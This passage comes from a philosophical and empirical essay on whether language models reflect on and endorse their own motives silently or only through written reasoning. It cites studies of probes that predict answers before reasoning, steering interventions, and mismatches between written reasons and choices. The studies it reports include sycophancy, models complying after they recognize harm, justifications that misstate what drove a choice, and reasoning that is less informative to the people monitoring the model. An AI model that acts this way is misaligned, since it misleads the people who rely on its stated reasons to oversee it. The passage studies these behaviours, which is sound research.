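The evidence makes the effect condition plausible for version B, because silent states about honesty can change what a model does. It also gives some support for ownership, because some models recognize their own words, and for appraisal, if "damn" means what it seems to mean. But these results come from different models doing different tasks, and no experiment here shows a single silent process that represents a motive as the model's own, judges it and acts on that judgment.

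Version C has the same gaps but more room for computation. Its extra loops would help if the layers that assess an inclination come before the ones that register it. Researchers could also compare the network's leanings across loops and, if it leans toward "Yes" after one loop and "No" after three, investigate what changed. Dehaene and Naccache see the lack of self-sustaining activity as a major difference between transformers and brains, and loops make up for a little of that lack between one token and the next. For now, the case for reflection in version C is based on what the loops could do.

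### An experiment to tell appraisal from retrieval

The following design is a proposal, not a published study. It uses a standard that no model can have learned in training and an inclination that nobody mentions in the prompt.

Researchers make two copies of a model. By rewarding its choices, they give one copy a preference for reference letters that open with the worker's punctuality, and the other a preference for letters that open with teamwork. No training text describes either preference. Each copy then sees two equally accurate drafts, one of each kind, along with an invented office rule:

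- Under the punctuality rule, writers who prefer punctuality openings may follow their preference, and writers who prefer teamwork openings must pass the choice to a colleague.
- Under the teamwork rule, it is the other way round.

The model has to answer at once, with a single letter for one of the drafts or for "pass".

| | Punctuality rule | Teamwork rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that prefers punctuality | Chooses the punctuality draft | Passes |
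| Copy that prefers teamwork | Passes | Chooses the teamwork draft |

Write a = 1 for a preference for punctuality and a = −1 for teamwork, and r = 1 for the punctuality rule and r = −1 for the teamwork rule. The verdict on the preference is then

v = a × r

where 1 means that the model may follow it and −1 that it may not. A copy that retrieves a fixed verdict will give the same answer under both rules. If the copies read the rule but have no access to their own preferences, they will give the same answers as each other. Only a network that combines the two will produce the pattern in the table. Researchers shouldn't train the copies on the task itself, because that could teach them the answers.

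Correct answers alone wouldn't show how the network reached them. If it appraises its preference, a state in the middle layers should carry *a*, and a state in a later layer should carry *v*. Neither the preference alone nor the rule alone should be enough to predict the state for *v*. Researchers could find the two states using some pairs of traits and test them on other pairs.

They would then intervene on the state for a, replacing "prefers punctuality" with "prefers teamwork" without changing the prompt. This should reverse both the state for v and the answer. Reversing v directly should also change the answer but not a, and it should still work in later layers, where changing a no longer affects the answer. In a similar timing check by Gurnee and colleagues, swapping an intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer.

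Three controls matter here:

- A random change of the same size should do much less. Otherwise the researchers may only be disrupting the network.
- With no rule in the prompt, replacing the state for a should leave the model's choice of draft alone. If the choice changes, the researchers have altered the preference and not just the network's representation of it.
- When the prompt says that a colleague named Dana prefers teamwork openings and asks whether *she* may follow her preference, the replacement should have no effect. If it changes that answer too, the state isn't specifically about the model.

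Rewording the rules and drafts would test for stability. Running the same trials on a looped model with one loop and then several would show whether extra depth helps.

The most useful comparison would be with written reasoning. If a model produces the right pattern when it can write first but fails when it has to answer at once, writing contributes something to its reflection that its silent computation can't, though that may only be additional computational depth. If the model succeeds silently, researchers could hold the verbalizable part of its hidden states fixed and check whether the verdict still reaches the output. If it does, the appraisal wasn't in a form that the model could readily have put into words.

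A failure would be harder to interpret, because training may give a model preferences it cannot detect, and people have many such preferences too. A success would show that the model can silently judge an inclination by a rule it has been given, but not that it cares about the rule or does anything similar with the manager's request. To test the latter, researchers would have to replace the trained preference with the wish to please and vary whether pleasing someone is the purpose of the task, as in a birthday toast, or a poor reason, as in a reference.

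## What follows if the deciding happens outside the words

No experiment has shown a network silently judging one of its own motives, but researchers can often predict what a model will choose before it writes any reasoning. If the choice is already fixed by then, written misgivings like those in the reference letter may look like deliberation but come too late to be part of the decision. The implications for the model's values would depend on what words contribute to reflection, a question with at least four defensible answers.

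### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at that last colon, before the model had written anything. They sorted 500 questions per task by the answer the model went on to give, and subtracted one average state from the other:

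w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no"

They used w as a probe, a simple detector that reads information out of hidden states. For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon pointed along w. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

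The table averages their figures over the five models. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the models could write out their reasoning.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Change in accuracy from writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

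Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the logic answers while writing but usually have the other answers beforehand. Their results only partly fit this conclusion. Writing helped with sports almost as much as with logic, yet the sports answers were still easy to predict. The model that improved most on the logic questions when it wrote, from 65 to 90 percent, was also the one whose logic answers the probe predicted best.

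Actions can be predictable too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between using a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two models on two benchmarks, and a probe applied before the first token of reasoning scored above 0.9 in all four combinations. Its predictions matched those of a probe applied at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

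Another method is to interrupt the model after each sentence of reasoning and make it answer immediately. When Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions. It wrote about 760 more tokens, on average, after the last change.

### Problems that need the writing

The results are very different on multi-step arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used the same method of interruption on school mathematics problems. The models got 1.5 percent right from the question alone. After the first step, they could answer fewer than 4 percent of the problems they eventually solved.

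*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, reason on easy and hard questions. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing an early answer, and by having another model read the text so far. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the model reading the text could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, at least for DeepSeek-R1, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS. Sudden realizations and other changes of course in the text occurred almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift. So a model may write reasoning after settling on an answer,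 but at least some of its written second thoughts reflect real changes inside the model.

Studies of refusal are closer to the case of a misleading reference than studies of recall questions or science problems, but they seem to disagree. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the hidden state at the first token of reasoning already strongly encodes whether a model will refuse, and that this closely matches its final response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model varied much less in whether it refused when a single piece of written reasoning was held fixed. If the model always decided before it started writing, which reasoning it wrote shouldn't matter. Both results could be right if the model leans strongly one way from the start on most requests, and the written reasoning affects the outcome in close cases.

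A model's tendency to please the user may develop later than its tendency to refuse. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes at the end of the prompt were only 55 to 68 percent accurate at predicting whether four models would side with the user, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy had reached 73 to 78 percent by the sentence in which the reasoning sided with the user. The pull toward agreeing could therefore grow while the model is writing, even if the written misgivings seem only to hold back a pull that was already there.

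Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak* that the timing of a decision can differ even between versions of one model. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. When it reasoned first, a probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 they got from the conversation text alone, and 0.976 after it. For a version they trained to decide at once, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

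### Why a prediction doesn't show a decision

A hidden state can contain the facts from which a choice will follow without containing the choice. In the same way, someone who knows that Tom is tired and that the film lasts four hours can predict that he will leave early, even if Tom hasn't yet decided to. Cox and colleagues accept something like this about their own probes, which seem to pick up general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a thought like "my answer is no". If a sentence describes Julius Caesar using a telephone, a state that represents this as impossible will predict the answer very well, but the model may still have to draw the conclusion.

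A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer can also be detecting only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had models solve puzzles by considering several candidates. They trained two probes on the hidden states just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, one to identify that candidate and the other to identify the eventual answer. For one model, the first probe was right 97 percent of the time and the second 22 percent, compared with 19 percent for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. In a different model answering general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues don't know why, because they changed the task and the type of probe along with the model.

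Mendi and Bent warn that a probe placed near the end of the reasoning may simply recover what the model has just written, which could account for part of their 0.976 score. This problem hardly affects a probe that reads the colon before the reasoning starts, since the model is still some way from writing its answer.

Causal interventions ought to help here. When Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the hidden states, the models changed their answers more often than they did after equally large changes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when one model, pushed toward "yes", wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning remained true, but the answer no longer followed from it. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11 and 79 percent of tool choices with their strongest interventions.

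But in both studies the researchers kept altering the model's internal state while it wrote, including when it produced its answer. Cox and colleagues admit that part of the effect may come from directly biasing the final token. To show that the state before the reasoning determines the answer, researchers would have to change that state once and then leave the network alone. Being able to force an early answer also doesn't show that the later reasoning served no purpose. It could be a check, like adding up a bill a second time, which usually gives the same total but can catch a mistake.

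The safest reading is that models often start out leaning toward an answer and usually end up giving it, especially on easy questions. Whether that early leaning could already be an endorsement is both a philosophical and an empirical question.

### Words as what endorsing consists in

On one view, to endorse a value is to put one's approval into words, aloud or silently. A system that never does this may have very good dispositions, but it endorses nothing. In a passage Buckner quotes, Plato's Socrates comes close to this view when he defines opinion as silent talk with oneself. If this view is right, the early probes detect only what the model is disposed to say, and the endorsement comes later, if at all.

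The best argument for the view is that silent states may leave open what the agent is endorsing. A looped model, for instance, could refuse without settling which consideration it was acting on, and then there may be no fact about its reason for refusing until it writes one down. In the 1970s, Charles Taylor made a related point about people. He argued that when someone finds words for a vague sense of what matters to her, the words partly shape that sense rather than merely describe something already definite.

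The main objection is that written reasons are too easy to produce. One user in the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the researchers added a list of numbers to its hidden states to push it toward using a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available tool was the volume control, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. If writing a reason were enough for endorsement, the researchers would have made the model endorse this action by adding those numbers.

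A defender of the view that reflection must be put into words will say that the words have to be sincere. Sincerity depends on how the words relate to the rest of the speaker's mind, for example on whether she is ready to act on them. The defender can consistently treat that readiness as a mere disposition, but then a good part of what makes the words an endorsement is silent.

### Words as a report

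On the opposite view, the silent process is the reflection, and the text is evidence about it, just as a witness's statement is evidence about an accident. Version B of the reference letter, in which the model answers "No" at once, could then involve as much reflection as version A, in which it writes out its misgivings. A model could also reflect well but give a poor account of its reflection.

Hidden states sometimes contain more than the text does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step of a model's reasoning predicted whether the model would reach the right answer, with a score of 0.787. A classifier that read only the words of the same step scored about 0.2 lower. Hidden states can also sometimes carry the results of written reasoning when the words themselves are absent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions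 for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from runs with written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17 percent of the copied states recovered the answer in one model and 28 percent in another.

If a model's written reasoning is only evidence of how it decides, that evidence can be better for some models than for others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to people monitoring the model than its predecessor's was.

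The trouble with this view is that there is often nothing to report yet. Before Mendi and Bent's model reasoned, its hidden states gave little sign of whether it would speak up, and they mostly didn't match the reason it later gave for doing so. The model seems to have put the reason together as it wrote. In the early-error study, the hidden states did contain a signal that reasoning had gone wrong, but it was diagnostic and not causal, as stated in the paper's subtitle. A silent signal that has no effect on what the model does next is a poor candidate for reflection.

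Someone who holds the view can reply that the appraisal happens silently between the words, perhaps spread over all the forward passes that produce the misgivings. That may well be right, but each token also changes what the later passes compute, so the text affects the appraisal as well as describing it.

### Words as a commitment

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) distinguishes avowing an attitude from attributing it to oneself. A woman in analysis might accept, on her analyst's word and good evidence, that she resents her brother. She then knows about her resentment much as she might know about somebody else's. To avow it, she would have to consider whether her brother has given her reason to resent him, and her answer would have to affect what she feels.

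Moran borrows another case from Sartre. A gambler who has resolved to quit passes the tables and wonders how strong his resolution will prove. He is now treating it as a fact about his psychology that he can use to predict his behavior, so he has already stopped relying on it. His resolution has force only if he continues to stand by it. Ambardekar (2024) notes in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* that, for Moran and Adam Leite, when people sincerely state why they believe something, the statement can itself make that their reason for believing it.

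A written verdict can bind a model mechanically, because it stays in the context, the text the model takes as input. Buckner thinks a pure language model imitates a stable point of view only as long as something stable in its prompt supports one. If so, a model that has written "I won't mislead the next employer" may keep to it largely because it wrote it down.

Some evidence suggests that moral deliberation in words has this effect. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that judge an action wrong and then take it anyway. Writing about what was at stake moved two such models' choices back toward their own judgment, and did so more than an equally long task with no moral content, so extra tokens alone can't explain the change. One of the models rarely finished its reasoning within the limit, so its result is about deliberation that the researchers cut short. *Think Before You Lie*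 (2026) concludes that reasoning leads models to honesty. In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises the model for a teammate's analysis, and the model must choose between correcting the manager and accepting the praise. It chooses either at once or after deliberating for up to 64 sentences.

The difficulty is that written reasoning influences a model no matter who wrote it. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues found that the models rarely needed their written reasoning. Yet when the researchers replaced it with incorrect reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* similarly finds that a model given a completed piece of reasoning tends to follow the stated answer rather than retrace the steps. A forged diary entry might also influence someone who had forgotten what she really wrote, but it wouldn't be her commitment. For a written verdict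 to work as an avowal, the model would have to treat it differently from an identical sentence that someone else had inserted. Some models can tell inserted words from their own, at least in tests with the word "bread", but researchers would need to test whether this affects how much a verdict influences them.

Commitments of this kind are also short-lived by human standards. When the conversation ends, the sentence goes with it unless something stores it.

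### Owning a value and answering for it

Gary Watson, whose objection about endless higher-order desires had been hard for Frankfurt to answer, argued in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) that people use "responsibility" to mean two different things. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she values and so reflects well or badly on her. She is accountable for it if other people are entitled to make demands of her and hold her to them. Suppose a musician gives up her ideals for a dull, secure job. One might call the choice cowardly and attribute the cowardice to her, even though there may be nobody entitled to hold her to account for it.

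Applied to reflection, this suggests that the dispute over words combines two questions, whether a value is the model's own and whether the model can answer to others for what it does. A silent endorsement might be enough to make honesty a model's own value. But to answer to the next employer for a misleading letter, the model would need words to understand a complaint and respond to it. Ambardekar describes a similar view about responsibility for beliefs, on which holding someone responsible presupposes that she can understand what is being demanded and use this understanding to regulate her beliefs. Understanding a demand normally requires language, but she could regulate her beliefs silently.

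The best argument for this view is that it explains why each of the others seems partly right. Attributability fits Frankfurt's remark that people take responsibility for their attitudes on the run, and accountability fits the thought that someone who can't say why she acted hasn't fully answered for what she did.

But the two may not be fully separable. Anyone who accepts Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public will doubt that a value could be fully one's own while closed to other people's questions. And if what a model says about itself has no connection with what silently moves it, the model answers for its conduct like a press officer who has never met the people making the decisions. This can be avoided only if other people's demands can change the silent value, as a remark from Robert's spouse changed what he did about the doctor. The question then has two parts that depend on each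 other.

It is also unclear whether accountability applies to a model at all. For Watson, accountability involves liability to sanctions and raises the question of whether they are fair. It isn't obvious what a sanction against a language model would be, and the next employer would probably complain to the manager or to the company that built the model.

### A letter that contradicts the reasoning

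The four views disagree most clearly when a model's text conflicts with its hidden states. Suppose the model writes that a glowing letter would mislead the next employer and that the manager's hopes are a poor reason to agree, but then writes the letter anyway. Suppose also that researchers find a hidden state that tracks how much the manager wants the model to agree, and that the model refuses when they weaken it.

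Something like this does happen. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning of several models with weak safety training. On harmful requests, the refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning, as if the model had recognized the harm, then dropped sharply at the end, and the model complied. The conflict there was between earlier and later hidden states. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a mismatch between words and choices, with some models giving high-minded moral justifications for choices based on much cruder considerations.

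| What words do | What the model endorses here | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| Constitute endorsement | Honesty, which it then fails to act on | Whether the statement was sincere |
| Report it | Not honesty, if the report is false | Whether anything silent appraised the wish to please |
| Commit the speaker | Honesty, if the written verdict has any hold on it | What the model does when someone quotes the verdict back |
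| Make it answerable | Whatever its silent appraisal favored, though its own words are grounds for complaint | Whether a complaint changes what moves it |

The researchers have found in the hidden states an inclination to please managers, and it affects the letter. This doesn't show that pleasing managers is what the model *really* values, even if words are only a report. To call the inclination an endorsed value, the researchers would also need to show ownership and appraisal, two of the four conditions for silent reflection. Nothing in the case suggests that the network ever considered its wish to please and approved of it, so the false report may conceal no reflection at all.

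On the view that words constitute endorsement, the model is like Sharon, who smokes against her will. But we have little reason to prefer this description to the simpler one, that the model has learned to write misgivings before letters, unless its written verdict also shows up elsewhere, as Sharon's rejection of smoking might show up in regret.

If the words are a commitment, a single lapse is only weak evidence that the commitment wasn't real, because people break commitments they really made. If the next employer quotes the model's own sentence back to it, the model might withdraw the letter and turn down the next such request without being reminded. Or it might apologize gracefully and write the next letter in the same way, like Frank, who sincerely disowned his fear and still stayed away from the doctor.

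On Watson's distinction, the letter itself is evidence of what moves the model. The written reasoning makes the model's position worse because it states the reason against the letter, so the model can't be excused for failing to notice that reason.

### Words supplied by a translator

Tools that translate hidden states into words might seem to remove the conflict, because we could then read the silent process directly. Han and colleagues mention two. A tuned lens is trained, for each layer, to turn a hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a separate run of the model, with a prompt that gets the model to put the state's content into words.

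Suppose such a tool turns a state in the reference-letter case into "I want the manager to be happy with me." It seems wrong to call this sentence the model's avowal, even though it is in the first person and, with Patchscopes, the model's own weights produced it. A court interpreter's English counts as the witness's testimony because the witness was trying to tell the court something, but a hidden state partway through a forward pass isn't addressed to anyone. The tool also has to output one sentence when several might fit the state about equally well. "I want the manager to be happy" and "managers like to hear yes" might both fit, yet only the first describes a motive of the model's.

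So the translation begins as a third party's description, like the analyst's remark about the brother. If words only report reflection, an accurate translation would be better evidence of that reflection than the model's own account. But its authority would come only from its accuracy, and it wouldn't be a statement by the model.

The sentence could become the model's own articulation if the model adopted it. Researchers could put the translation into the context and ask whether the wish it describes is a good reason to write the letter. If the model answered no, and the hidden pull then weakened and stayed weak on later requests, the case would be very similar to that of Robert, whose spouse supplied the words he came to accept.

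A model inclined to please might agree with any description of itself that a researcher offers. As a control, researchers could also show it false translations, such as "I want to get back at this worker". If the model accepts these just as readily, its agreement with the true one is worthless as evidence. Accepting only the accurate ones would be stronger evidence, though the model might be guessing from what usually motivates assistants. The researchers could rule that out by training the model to have an unusual motive, such as the preference for letters that open with punctuality, and checking whether it accepts that description only when it has that preference.
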